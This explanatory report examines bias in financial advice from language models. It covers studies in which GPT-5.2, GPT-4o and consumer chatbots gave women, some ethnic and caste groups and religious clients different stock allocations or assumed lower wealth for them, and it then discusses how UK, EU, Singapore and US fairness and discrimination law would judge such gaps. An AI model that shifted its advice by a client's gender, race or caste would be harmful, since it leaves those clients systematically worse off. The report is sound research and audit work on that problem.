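The simulated clients are not perfectly matched. The software replaced ages, incomes and savings but left other facts unchanged. For example, the 25-year-old's rent stayed at $1,700 a month even though the software had lowered the income. Women in the survey were more likely to discuss debt, which an adviser has good reason to take into account. Some of the gap in advice between men's and women's prompts may therefore be ordinary tailoring.

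Other differences are harder to defend. The researchers drew prompts at random, so they could compare the model's recommendations to simulated people with similar ages, incomes and savings who raised different topics. When a prompt mentioned the economy, usually out of worry about inflation or a recession, the model recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of income and holding 2 points less in stocks. The researchers regard this as sensible caution. But a recession is just as much of a threat to a client who doesn't mention it, so two similar clients could receive different advice because only one of them brought up the economy.

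### The writer's gender and the label

Comparing men's and women's prompts can't show whether the model reacted to gender itself. To find out, Choukhmane's team took the 83% of prompts that gave no sign of the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random each time the simulation used one. Many prompts by women therefore carried a male label, and the reverse. The researchers then estimated the two effects together:

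change in stock share = *a* × (a woman wrote the prompt) + *b* × (the label says "woman") + differences between age, income and job groups

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. For diversified stock funds, *a* was −0.96 points and *b* was −0.54 points, which gives these differences from a man's prompt with a male label:

| | Label "I am a man" | Label "I am a woman" |
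|---|---|---|
| A man wrote the prompt | 0 | −0.54 |
| A woman wrote the prompt | −0.96 | −1.50 |

About two-thirds of the combined gap comes from what men and women write, which the researchers call demand, and one-third comes from the model's reaction to the label, which they call supply. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.15 points. If the errors are independent, the label's share could plausibly be between about a fifth and a half.

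The split applies to one year's advice, not to the $60,000 gap in wealth, because adding a label changes the prompt that people actually wrote. An assistant may also infer gender from subtler signs or from its memory of past conversations. The pattern also depended on the type of investment. Women's prompts led to slightly smaller holdings of individual stocks, cryptocurrency and similar assets, and the label did not affect those holdings. There was no statistically reliable gender gap in the recommended rate of saving.

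They repeated the experiment with the labels "I am Black", "I am Asian" and "I am White". Prompts by Black respondents led to 0.66 points more in diversified stock funds than prompts by white respondents, and prompts by Asian respondents led to 0.65 points less. The labels themselves had no detectable effect, with estimates of +0.03 points for "I am Black" and −0.16 points for "I am Asian". The Asian estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be about −0.5 points, nearly as large as the effect of the female label. Choukhmane and his co-authors suggest that AI companies may train their models harder against racial bias than against gender bias. They add that such training would target plain statements of race like these, and that a name or a dialect might still change the advice.

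A second test measured how much of the variation between runs came from converting the replies into figures. Converting the same reply five times gave a median standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 6.5 for the full process, so most of the variation came from GPT-5.2 writing new advice each time.

For one client asking once, random variation between runs matters much more than the gender label. On Robin's $60,000, the label's effect of 0.54 percentage points is $324, while two runs of the same prompt typically differ by several thousand dollars. But the random variation largely cancels out over many clients and many years, whereas the label shifts every woman's advice in the same direction.

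A firm can remove the effect of an explicit gender label by deleting it from the prompt before the model receives it. Most of the gap would remain, because it comes from everything else people write.

### One word changed in 33 models

Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, ran a matched-pair test on 33 widely used LLMs from five companies, using prompts that were identical except for the word "man" or "woman". The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less than men into stock funds. The gap persisted across companies, model generations and levels of model complexity. It shrank when the prompt gave more information about the investor, but did not disappear.

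For Robin, a gap of 1.8 points means $1,080 less in stocks. If stocks return 5% a year above inflation and bonds 1%, as in the earlier example, cutting the stock share from 60% to 58.2% leaves Robin with about $2,400 (1.7%) less at 67. Few people would notice a gap this small in a single recommendation. The 1.8-point gap is more than three times the effect of the female label on GPT-5.2, but the two studies asked for different things, so the sizes are not strictly comparable.

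### Seven chatbots and three households

Swarn Chatterjee and Brenda Cude of the University of Georgia and Gianni Nicolini of Rome's Tor Vergata university put the same three questions to seven consumer chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity). According to the University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, the first was how much a 30-year-old with a non-working spouse, two children and a $100,000 salary should keep for emergencies. The second was how much a retired couple should withdraw from their savings each year, and the third was how the 30-year-old, who has a low tolerance for risk, should invest $300,000.

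White reports in *AI Financial Advice May Be More Dangerous Than You Think* that recommended emergency savings varied across chatbots from $19,500 to $37,500, and the recommended share in stocks from 15% to 40%. Gemini declined to recommend a share in stocks and suggested seeing a professional.

The researchers then changed the race and gender of the head of the household. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans, while Claude recommended $37,500 for everyone. Chatterjee guesses that a model may assume a man from a minority would take longer to find a new job. According to Quartz (2026), DeepSeek put 75% in bonds for the African American man's household and 30% for those of the white man and the white woman. Meta AI, by contrast, recommended the most stocks to the African American man.

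These differences are hard to interpret without knowing how often the researchers ran each prompt. In a conference summary of the study, Cude, Nicolini and Chatterjee (2026) describe giving each chatbot one prompt per situation and then changing the race or gender, and they mention no repeat runs. According to Quartz, they used the free versions and submitted every prompt within one week in August 2025. They therefore appear to have run each prompt only once. If so, the results can't separate bias from random variation in the chatbots' answers.

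Suppose a chatbot recommends 30% in bonds two-thirds of the time and 75% the rest of the time, regardless of who asks. If three households each get one run, there is a 67% chance that they won't all receive the same advice. DeepSeek's exact pattern of 75% for the African American man and 30% for the other two would occur by chance 15% of the time (⅓ × ⅔ × ⅔).

That example is unfavourable to the study. A chatbot that switches between two or three standard portfolios can easily produce a gap of 45 points by chance. Chance would be a poor explanation if DeepSeek's answers varied only as much as GPT-5.2's, because the gap would then be almost five times the standard deviation of the difference. The researchers also made about 40 comparisons (seven chatbots, three questions and two changed households, less Gemini's refusals), so a few gaps were likely to appear by chance. Five or ten runs of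 each prompt would have done much to show whether the gaps were real.

The evidence that chatbots differ from one another is stronger because the Bond University experiment also found large differences between models. However, the reports conflict on the recommended withdrawal rate. University of Georgia reports that all seven chatbots recommended withdrawing 4% a year for every household, but White reports that two recommended 5%, and Quartz specifies that those two did so only for some demographic profiles.

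### When the model has to guess the finances

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) presents 31,734 pieces of advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Mahajan created profiles from gender, age, education, employment, rural or urban home, district and caste, and asked GPT-4o once about each. The profiles don't include income, savings or debts. Along with the advice, the model had to estimate each person's wealth, monthly income and savings, now and after following the advice.

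Mahajan adds these three figures together and calls the sum "total resources". In the set that varied gender but not caste or district, GPT-4o assumed that men started with 60.1% more than otherwise identical women. After the advice, men averaged 386,900 rupees and women 263,600, a gap of 46.8%.

This gap measures what the model assumes about clients' finances, not how it treats clients whose finances are known to be equal. Indian men earn more than Indian women on average, so the guess may be roughly accurate for the groups as a whole. It is still a poor basis for advising a particular woman, because GPT-4o has underestimated her savings if they match a man's. The problem also arises outside artificial tests, because two-thirds of the people in the American survey described their finances without a dollar figure.

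The averages also exaggerate the typical gap, because a few old and wealthy profiles dominate them. The median man had 120,000 rupees after the advice, 20% more than the median woman, who had 100,000.

Mahajan reports that adding the person's district cut the gap from 46.8% to 7.9%, and concludes that GPT-4o relies less on gender when given this information. The comparison does not support this conclusion, because the set without districts covers ages 18 to 70, while the set with districts covers only 25-year-olds, whose estimated resources are small. Among 25-year-olds, the median gap after the advice was 6.7% without the district and 15.4% with it. The 6.7% figure rests on only 54 pairs and could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether adding the district narrowed or widened the gap.

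The caste results do not have this flaw, since those profiles cover every age. India's government sorts citizens into a General category and three groups that qualify for affirmative action: Other Backward Classes, Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. With other details equal, GPT-4o estimated that total resources after the advice would be 72,600 rupees lower for Other Backward Classes, about 114,000 lower for Scheduled Castes and about 113,000 lower for Scheduled Tribes than for the General category. Profiles with no caste got about the same estimates as General ones, so the model treated the more privileged group as the default.

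It also mentioned government schemes in 34% of replies to General category profiles, compared with 71% for Scheduled Castes and 74% for Scheduled Tribes. Some of this is useful tailoring, because India reserves certain schemes for the latter two groups. It becomes a problem if the schemes replace other advice, and there is a small sign of that for Scheduled Castes, where 44% of replies mentioned risky assets such as stocks, compared with 50% for the General category.

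Mahajan reports that the model more often steered men towards investing and starting businesses, and women towards cautious saving, home-based work and community support. A second LLM, acting as judge, found bias in at least 94% of the male–female pairs in every subgroup, and human reviewers agreed with 97% of the judgments they checked. Simple keyword counts, however, showed only modest differences, such as risky assets in 53% of replies to men and 49% to women. Word-for-word similarity between paired replies was low, at 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, but two replies to the same profile would also differ. Mahajan ran each profile only once, so the study has no measure of that ordinary variation to compare with the 0.44.

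### Religion and the tone of the advice

In *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) deliberately studied only the language of the advice, not its substance. They had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok play an adviser to a client who wanted to invest in global stocks, buy a house or buy life insurance. Adviser and client could each be Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion, which makes 16 pairings. Across the three models and three decisions, that gives 144 combinations, and the 432 replies average three per combination.

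Only 12–18% of the replies, depending on the model and the decision, were free of what the researchers counted as religious bias. When adviser and client shared a religion, the replies almost always used explicitly religious language. Replies to clients with no stated religion often appealed to the adviser's faith. Replies about life insurance used more religious language than replies about stocks. Gemini showed more bias than Grok, and ChatGPT showed about as much as Grok.

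The content of the prompts may have caused much of this. Few people tell a chatbot which religion their adviser follows, so a model could reasonably treat the detail as relevant when it is included. The researchers defend the design with real cases where clients know the adviser's religion, such as Islamic savings accounts offered in mosques. Three replies per combination are too few to say much about any one pairing, though the overall totals are more reliable.

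Religion can be relevant to financial advice. Islamic law prohibits interest, so a Muslim client may want to avoid ordinary bonds, and that preference should change the portfolio. But the client has to state it. An adviser who assumes it from the client's religion is making the same kind of guess as one who assumes that women dislike risk.

### Why the findings disagree

Some studies find clear bias, some find small gaps and some find nothing. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) compared how much information models gave in reply to real users' questions from men and women and, to the researchers' surprise, found no large, systematic bias. The study did not focus on finance, though, and a reply to a woman can be just as informative while recommending fewer stocks.

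Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how much the prompt reveals about the client. Mahajan's test gave GPT-4o no information about people's finances, and the gaps were large. Foltyn and Olsson saw the gap shrink as they added information. The Bond University profiles stated every relevant fact, and the effects of gender and ethnicity were small or undetectable. When a prompt omits a fact, the model seems to infer it partly from the client's group.

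The Bond experiment could have missed Foltyn and Olsson's gap of 1.8 points even if it were present in full. The Bond models chose between portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in stocks, so a gap of that size would change the answer only for clients close to a boundary. If the models' underlying stock shares were spread evenly between 30% and 90%, with boundaries at 45% and 75%, lowering every woman's figure by 1.8 points would move 6% of women to a safer portfolio (2 × 1.8 ÷ 60). The odds of a riskier portfolio would then be about 1.2 times as high for men as for women. The smallest odds ratio that the Bond tests could reliably detect for gender was 1.3 for Claude and 1.5 for ChatGPT.

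Some of the signals researchers use to indicate a client's identity also carry financial information. Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024), in *Implicit bias in LLMs*, implied gender through stereotypically male or female professions in 2,400 requests to GPT-4. The model gave the implied women less risky advice, but professions differ in pay and job security, so it may have been responding to the job. Stating the client's gender avoids this problem, though it is also the signal that a company's bias training is most likely to have covered.

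The studies span several generations of models, and the older ones are out of date as a guide to what people use now. *Evaluating AI for Finance* (Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues, 2025) asked models to score the risk appetite of 1,720 invented people from ten countries, whose names signalled gender and nationality. LLaMA's and DeepSeek's scores differed by gender in opposite directions. The researchers also report that GPT-4o gave higher scores to Nigerian and Indonesian profiles. That pattern holds for profiles with a medium risk tolerance, but among those with a high tolerance, the Nigerian profiles had GPT-4o's lowest average. The differences between countries were also small compared with the model's general errors. GPT-4o scored the most cautious group about 7 points too high on a 42-point scale, while that group's country averages were within 1 point of each other.

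Newer models have not clearly eliminated the gap, which Foltyn and Olsson found in every generation they compared. The direction of the gap also varies by model. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended more stocks to women in the Bond experiment, though the evidence for this was weak. Results from testing one model are therefore a poor guide to how another will behave.

### How human advisers treat women

*Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?* (Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested human advisers by sending matched pairs of men and women, trained to pose as clients, to financial advice firms in Hong Kong. Financial planning firms were more likely to advise women than men to buy only individual securities or only local ones, which leaves a portfolio poorly diversified. Securities firms showed no such difference. The pairs could not match as closely as two AI prompts can, because a man and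 a woman also differ in manner and appearance, but the advisers believed the clients were real.

Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Differences in Financial Advice*, studied 27,000 real meetings at a large German bank. Advisers gave women more self-serving advice, recommending the bank's own expensive multi-asset funds to them more often and giving them rebates on sales fees less often. Surveys of clients and advisers suggest that advisers used gender as a rough guide to a client's financial knowledge. On average, female clients did know less, were less confident and paid less attention to price, but a woman who knew as much as a male client could still get a worse deal.

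This kind of bias can cost clients more than the gaps in LLM advice. A fund that charges half a percentage point more a year takes an extra $300 a year from savings of $60,000, while holding 1.8 points less in stocks costs about $43 a year at the assumed returns. The German advisers also had an incentive, since the bank earned more from its own funds. That incentive is absent when an LLM gives advice without commissions, although its owner could introduce one by favouring certain products.

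Human advisers and LLMs also make opposite mistakes with a client's own answers. Eyting, Hett and colleagues conclude in *Unintended Discrimination in Financial Advice* that human advisers rely too much on stereotypes about groups and too little on the individual's risk preferences. The LLMs in the retest audit followed the individual's answer too closely. An adviser who gives little weight to what a woman says about risk and assumes she is cautious will give her more consistent advice than an LLM would, but that advice may be consistently wrong for her.

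Human advice also depends heavily on who gives it. In an experiment by Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), professional advisers and LLMs recommended portfolios for invented clients. The human advisers' recommendations strongly reflected their own portfolios, though less so among older and more experienced advisers. A client of a cautious adviser would therefore get cautious advice for reasons unrelated to the client, much as the choice of chatbot affects the advice.

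Human advisers differ in their biases, so a woman who gets poor advice from one may do better with another. Switching may help less with LLMs, because Foltyn and Olsson found the same tilt in models from all five companies. But bias is much easier to find in an LLM. The Hong Kong researchers had to train actors and send them to firms, while anyone with access to a model can run a few hundred matched pairs in an afternoon and repeat the test after the next update.

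## How fair treatment and discrimination rules judge group differences

An AI adviser can keep every client within the suitable range and still place women slightly lower in it than men. Suitability rules don't address that pattern, but fair treatment rules and discrimination law do. Fair treatment rules cover how a firm treats its customers as a group and require it to look for such patterns. Discrimination law protects people from worse treatment linked to sex, race and certain other characteristics, and it usually depends on someone bringing a claim.

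### The Consumer Duty and the older Principle 6

For years the UK's main fair treatment rule was Principle 6 of the FCA's Principles for Businesses, which requires firms to pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly. Since 31 July 2023 most retail business has come under the Consumer Duty instead. The Duty combines Principle 12, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, with the detailed rules in the FCA's *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty*. Principle 12 sets a higher standard than Principle 6 and replaces it wherever it applies. Conduct that would have breached Principle 6 probably breaches the Duty too, but firms can no longer rely on the old guidance alone.

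Principle 12 requires firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. It does not entitle two similar clients to the same advice. The comparison between customers comes from the FCA's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes*, which requires a firm to be able to identify whether any group of customers gets different outcomes than another group with the same product. If one group's outcomes are worse, the firm must take appropriate action.

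The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) gives examples of bad faith that include using algorithms, including AI, that embed or amplify bias and lead to systematically worse outcomes for some groups, unless the firm can justify the difference objectively. The groups need not share a legally protected characteristic. The FCA suggests looking at long-standing customers, people in a particular region or those who bought through a particular channel. Low financial literacy is not a protected characteristic either, but a firm could also compare clients with low and high literacy, whose prompts led to a 4.1% gap in simulated wealth.

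The rules don't define a "worse" outcome or specify how large a gap must be to count. If a firm advises a woman to hold 58% in stocks and a man to hold 60%, she can expect less wealth but smaller losses in a bad year, so the firm could argue that the outcomes are different but equally good. That defence is weak if both clients named the same goal and the same limit on losses.

Small gaps are also hard to detect in a firm's own records. If recommended stock shares vary between clients with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a firm with 1,000 female and 1,000 male clients could reliably detect an average gap of about 3.1 points, and a firm with 10,000 of each could detect a gap of about 1 point. The smaller firm would probably miss the 1.8-point gap that Foltyn and Olsson found unless it tested matched pairs.

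Firms don't have to ask customers about protected characteristics such as ethnicity, but those that already hold the data should use it where possible. The FCA suggests that names and postcodes may sometimes serve as a proxy for ethnicity. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), a review that included a survey of 56 firms, found that some firms had little evidence of how outcomes differed between customer groups.

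The FCA is revising the Duty. Its consultation, *CP26/23 Consumer Duty* (2026), closed on 18 September and should lead to new rules in early 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA CP26/23 Consumer Duty* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six areas of change, including limiting the Duty to customers who live in the UK, but group monitoring is not among them.

Clients cannot sue a firm for breaching the Duty, because the FCA decided against a private right of action when it made the rules. They can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but they rarely know what other customers were told.

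### Fair dealing in Singapore and in the CFA Institute's code

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, first issued fair dealing guidelines in 2009 and extended them to all financial institutions, products and customers on 30 May 2024. The law firm Reed Smith reports that institutions should be able to justify differential treatment of "any customer or group of customers" with relevant and reliable information or data. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS expands application of fair dealing guidelines to all financial institutions* adds that institutions should explain the basis of their assessments.

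The words "any customer" bring this text closer to individual fairness than the Consumer Duty is. If Sam is told 50% and Robin 60%, a Singaporean firm needs a reason, and a random draw by the software is not relevant information about either of them. However, the passage comes from guidance on assessing product applications, so its application to investment advice is less certain. MAS guidelines are also not law, so breaching them is not an offence, but it counts against an institution in supervision.

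ASIFMA (2025), a trade association for Asian securities firms, argued that suitability for target customers could not apply to research reports, which are not written for any particular client. MAS replied that institutions should achieve all the outcomes in the guidelines and, where the guidelines differ from global practice, follow whichever is stricter.

The CFA Institute's *Standard III(B) Fair Dealing* requires individual members of this professional body for investment analysts, and candidates for its qualification, to deal "fairly and objectively with all clients" when making recommendations. The standard deliberately omits the word "equally" because clients have different needs and no adviser can reach all of them at the same moment. Advisers may give better service to clients who pay more, provided they disclose the levels of service, offer them to everyone and don't disadvantage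 other clients. A firm could therefore sell access to a stronger AI model on those terms.

Some of the standard's worked examples concern timing, such as an analyst who tells his best clients about a share at lunch, a week before everyone else. The part on changed recommendations is the most relevant to an AI adviser. When an adviser's view changes materially, the adviser must tell all current clients and take particular care to reach those who acted on the earlier advice. If a model update lowers the recommended stock allocation for people like Robin from 60% to 50%, telling only the clients who happen to ask again would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

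### Discrimination law in Britain and the EU

The Equality Act 2010 covers services in Great Britain, and Northern Ireland has its own legislation. Section 29 bars anyone who provides a service to the public, paid or free, from discriminating, so it isn't confined to licensed financial firms. Discrimination can mean giving someone worse service as well as refusing to serve them.

Section 13 defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another because of a protected characteristic. Motive doesn't matter. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a 61-year-old man had to pay to use a swimming pool that his wife, also 61, entered free, because the council waived the fee for people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords ruled in his favour because he would have had the same treatment as his wife but for his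 sex. Only direct age discrimination can be justified, by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

Under section 19, indirect discrimination occurs when a firm applies the same practice to everyone but the practice puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The firm can defend any such practice by showing that it is proportionate.

Two EU directives use very similar definitions. Directive 2004/113/EC covers sex in access to goods and services, and Directive 2000/43/EC covers racial or ethnic origin in a wider range of fields that includes services. Both remain in force, although a 2024 directive replaced their provisions on national equality bodies, but not their definitions. The directives take effect through national laws, some of which go further. Germany's law, for example, also covers age in certain mass-market contracts. In 2008,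 the European Commission proposed an EU-wide ban on age discrimination in services, but the proposal stalled among the member states.

### What remains in the United States

The United States has no general federal ban on discrimination in financial advice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination based on sex, race, age and other characteristics, but only in credit transactions. It would therefore apply to a lender that used AI to set loan terms, but not to advice to hold 60% of one's savings in stocks. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on public accommodations, covers places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, and does not prohibit sex discrimination.

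The remaining federal protection is 42 U.S.C. 1981, which descends from the Civil Rights Act of 1866. It gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens", including the right to a contract's benefits. It therefore covers a client's relationship with a private adviser, but it prohibits only racial discrimination, which courts read to include discrimination based on ancestry and ethnicity. The claimant must prove intent and, since the Supreme Court's *Comcast* decision in 2020, must also show that the loss would not have happened but for race.

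State and city laws fill part of the gap. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers every kind of business establishment, though it too generally requires proof of intent. New York City's Human Rights Law allows claims over unintended group effects. Many other states have public accommodation laws, though they differ in which businesses they cover.

| Law | Characteristics protected in investment advice | Unintended group effects |
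|---|---|---|
| Equality Act 2010 | Sex, race, religion, disability, age (adults) and others | Unlawful unless justified |
| Directive 2004/113/EC | Sex | Unlawful unless justified |
| Directive 2000/43/EC | Racial or ethnic origin | Unlawful unless justified |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | None, since it covers only credit | Not applicable |
| 42 U.S.C. 1981 | Race | Not covered |
| Unruh Civil Rights Act | Sex, race, religion, disability and others, with age not listed | Generally not covered |
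| New York City Human Rights Law | Sex, race, age and others | Unlawful unless justified |

### Identical prompts, except for the word "woman"

Suppose Robin's prompt says "I am a woman" and the adviser recommends 50% in stocks. If the prompt instead says "I am a man" and nothing else changes, it recommends 60%. Both recommendations pass every suitability test because they fall within Robin's suitable range of 45% to 67%. Under the earlier assumptions, though, the woman ends up with almost $13,000 less at 67.

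If a group label causes an AI to give matched clients different advice, this looks like direct discrimination under the Equality Act. A matched-pair test closely resembles the legal comparison, because the Act requires that the two people's circumstances not differ materially. The firm could not defend the difference as proportionate, since for direct discrimination that defence exists only for age. Lack of intent would not be a defence either.

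The firm's better argument is that a lower stock share is not less favourable treatment, since it also means smaller losses. A 1989 House of Lords decision makes that argument difficult. Birmingham offered fewer grammar school places to girls than to boys, and the court did not require proof that grammar schools were better, only that girls had lost a choice that many people reasonably valued. An investment with a higher expected return, within a loss limit the client has already accepted, seems to be that kind of choice.

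Discrimination is harder to prove, because a gap of 10 points between two single replies might be due to chance. But once a claimant shows facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the burden of proof passes to the firm. A consistent gap across several hundred matched pairs might be enough to shift that burden. A firm that had never rerun its own prompts would then struggle to offer another explanation.

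The measured gaps are much smaller than 10 points, at 0.54 points for the female label on GPT-5.2 and 1.8 points across the 33 models. Section 13 sets no minimum, but few people would sue over a difference worth about $2,400 at retirement. The FCA is better placed to act, because a small difference repeated across 100,000 women adds up to a substantial sum.

The result is probably the same in the EU, under national laws that implement Directive 2004/113/EC. In most of the United States, the woman would have no federal discrimination claim. California's law nominally protects her, but it is unclear whether a model's unplanned reaction to a word would count as intentional discrimination by the firm that uses it. A similar doubt applies to section 1981 when a model gives safer portfolios to clients with Black or Hispanic names, as Gemini appeared to do in the Bond University experiment.

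### Whether women's longer lives justify different advice

A firm might argue that sex is relevant because women live longer. In 2023, a 65-year-old man could expect to live another 18.2 years and a woman another 20.7, according to the US National Center for Health Statistics. A longer retirement takes more money, so advice that ignores sex may leave women with too little.

The size of the effect depends on a standard formula. If savings earn 3% a year above inflation during retirement, the sum needed to pay a fixed income for *N* years is:

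savings needed = yearly income × (1 − 1.03^−*N*) ÷ 0.03

Robin's target of $120,000 would pay about $8,650 a year for 18.2 years. Paying the same income for 20.7 years takes 10% more, or $132,000. Reaching that sum by age 67 requires a return of about 3.2% a year instead of 2.8%, which raises the lowest suitable stock share from 45% to about 55%. The highest suitable share stays at 67% because it depends on the loss Robin can accept in one year.

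Women's longer lives are therefore a reason to give them more stocks, and can't explain why models recommend fewer. The risk of a crash just before retirement is a reason to reduce stocks as retirement approaches, for men as well as women, even if a crash would harm women more because their savings must last longer.

If a firm put more of women's portfolios in stocks on this basis, a man could complain that he had been denied the extra growth because of his sex. Whether accurate statistics would be a defence has long been disputed in insurance and pensions. Directive 2004/113/EC let countries allow insurers to charge men and women different prices where reliable data showed different risks. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down that exception with effect from 21 December 2012. The court reasoned that the directive treats men and women as comparable for insurance,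 so an exception with no end date defeated its purpose. Britain repealed its own exception for insurers on the day the ruling took effect and has not restored it since leaving the EU.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a city water department that made women pay almost 15% more into its pension fund because they would, on average, draw pensions for longer. The court accepted the statistics but ruled against the department because many women would not live as long as the average man. If lifespans after 65 vary with a standard deviation of about nine years, a randomly chosen man outlives a randomly chosen woman roughly 42% of the time.

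*Manhart* rests on employment law and *Test-Achats* on premiums and benefits, so neither case concerned advice. Charging a woman more also differs from telling her that women tend to live longer. Anyone may mention life expectancy, but the legal risk begins when the recommendation changes with the client's sex.

A firm can usually avoid the problem by planning for both sexes to reach an age that few people pass, such as 95. Planning for an average lifespan is risky because about half of people outlive it. For Robin, 28 years of the same income would cost about $162,000. Reaching that sum would require 77% in stocks, which is more than the limit on losses allows. The adviser would have to tell Robin to save more, work longer or accept less, whatever Robin's sex. Robin's answers to questions about smoking and health would also predict lifespan better than sex alone.

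### Different prompts from women and men

In Choukhmane and colleagues' experiment, about two-thirds of the gender gap in stock fund advice came from differences in what men and women wrote. A firm's adviser that takes free text could therefore recommend fewer stocks to women on average without ever seeing a client's gender.

Basing advice on whatever the client happens to write applies to everyone, so any disadvantage to women is a question of indirect discrimination. A woman does not have to explain why the practice affects women differently. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority candidates had lower pass rates in a civil service promotion test, for reasons nobody had identified. The UK Supreme Court held that statistics could establish the disadvantage. The employer could still defend the test as proportionate, or show that a particular candidate had failed for an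 unrelated reason.

Some of the gap would pass this test. A woman who describes her credit card debt should be told to repay it, and she is not in the same position as a man without debts. The firm could also say that the service is meant to respond to a client's own words, which is a legitimate aim.

Proportionality is the harder part of the defence for the firm to prove, because asking every client for the relevant facts before recommending anything would be a cheap and fairer alternative. The defence is stronger if the gap persists after all clients have answered the same questions, since the remaining difference may reflect what they want.

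Since January 2024 the Equality Act has also protected people who lack a protected characteristic but suffer substantially the same disadvantage as those who have it. A man who writes about groceries and family, and gets the lower stock allocation that women tend to get, could try to bring a claim.

The Consumer Duty suits this case better than litigation because the firm can see a pattern that no single client can, and it must investigate the cause and act on worse outcomes without waiting for a claimant. In the United States, New York City's law comes closest because it covers group effects. Section 1981 would not help the woman, because it requires intent and does not cover sex.

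### An older client who is told to hold fewer stocks

Age is both a protected characteristic and one of the facts that suitability rules require advisers to consider. A 64-year-old who will soon live on their investments has less time to recover from a market crash than a 30-year-old, so identical advice could be unsuitable for one of them.

Britain's ban on age discrimination in services, which took effect on 1 October 2012, came with a broad exception for financial services. The UK Government's guide for firms, *Equality Act 2010 and age discrimination* (2012), lists investment advice among the services covered. Firms may use age bands and age limits without justifying them, but a firm that uses a client's age to assess risk must base this on relevant information from a source on which it is reasonable to rely.

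Market histories and mortality tables would meet that condition, and so might a firm's documented rule for reducing stocks as retirement approaches, but patterns in an LLM's advice may not. In the retest audit, the models' average stock share for the boldest clients was 30 points lower for those 60 and over than for those under 40. If a firm adopts that cut because the model produced it, the firm may have no identifiable source for it. Under the guide, a provider can use the exception only if it can show that its information met the conditions.

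The guide defines risk broadly, as relating to the probability of future events. Working out how large a loss a client can bear before retirement seems to fall within that definition. The firm might still argue that choosing a portfolio is not an "assessment of risk", since the guide's examples come mainly from insurance and lending.

Even a lawful use of age can produce unsuitable advice. For example, two 64-year-olds may have equal savings, but one will start spending the money next year, while the other has a generous pension and is investing for a grandchild who will need the money in 25 years. Cutting both to 30% in stocks because of their age may satisfy the exception, but it fails the suitability test for the second client because it ignores a stated time horizon. An adviser who knows when a client will need the money and how much loss the client can bear gains little from also knowing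 the client's age.

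## Tailored advice against uniform advice

A firm could remove every difference between its clients' recommendations by telling them all to hold 60% in stocks. Reruns, the choice of model, a client's mood and the word "woman" would then have no effect on the advice. This would suit Robin, whose suitable range is about 45% to 67%. But a client who retires next year and can afford to lose only 5% of their savings would lose 18% if stocks fell by 30%. A 28-year-old who wants their savings to grow fivefold after inflation by age 67 would fall well short, because that goal requires about 80% in stocks at the returns assumed for Robin.

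This adviser would satisfy the individual fairness bound and pass any test that checks only for unwanted differences. A firm therefore also has to measure the wanted differences.

### Splitting the variation in advice

Suppose a tester sends a model many client profiles and runs each one several times. The profiles vary in relevant facts, such as goals, time horizon and ability to bear losses. They also vary, independently, in details that should not matter, such as gender and wording. The variance of the recommended stock share (its standard deviation squared) then splits into three parts:

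total variance = variance from relevant facts + variance from irrelevant details + variance between identical runs

If a detail changes how the model responds to a fact, that effect belongs with the irrelevant details.

Standard deviations of 20, 3 and 6.5 points give variances of 400, 9 and 42. About 89% of the variation comes from tailoring, 2% from irrelevant details and 9% from noise. A firm should try to raise the share due to tailoring. All three variances are zero for the adviser that always recommends 60%.

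Advice can have a high share of tailoring and still be bad. A model that recommended more stocks the closer a client came to retirement would score well, because time horizon is a relevant fact. The tester also has to check that the advice moves in the right direction and stays within each client's suitable range. Advice can also be consistently biased even when the share for irrelevant details is low. If women get 1.8 points less in stocks than men, as Foltyn and Olsson found, each group is 0.9 points from the average, which adds only 0.8 to a total variance of about 451. Matched pairs are a much better way to find such a gap.

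It is hard to decide how closely advice should follow a client's stated risk tolerance, because attitude to risk is relevant but the answers are noisy. If an adviser follows every answer closely, some of the variation in its advice will be noise that looks like tailoring. The usual test changes a client's profile and checks whether the advice changes. Bakshi and colleagues point out that this test rewards sensitivity to noisy answers, so they compare the size of the change with the spread of advice across clients.

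### What decided the portfolios of 1,000 invented clients

In *One Size Fits None* (2026), Jillian Ross and Andrew Lo of MIT tested how much of a client's profile LLMs use. They generated 1,000 clients by Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the range of each characteristic evenly and keeps the characteristics almost uncorrelated. Ages ran from 25 to 75, incomes from $15,000 to $920,000 and savings from nothing to $8.2 million. The profiles also included debts, dependants, education, marital status, investment experience, timeline and one of four levels of risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive. The low correlation let the researchers separate the effects of characteristics such as age and savings, but it also produced some unlikely clients.

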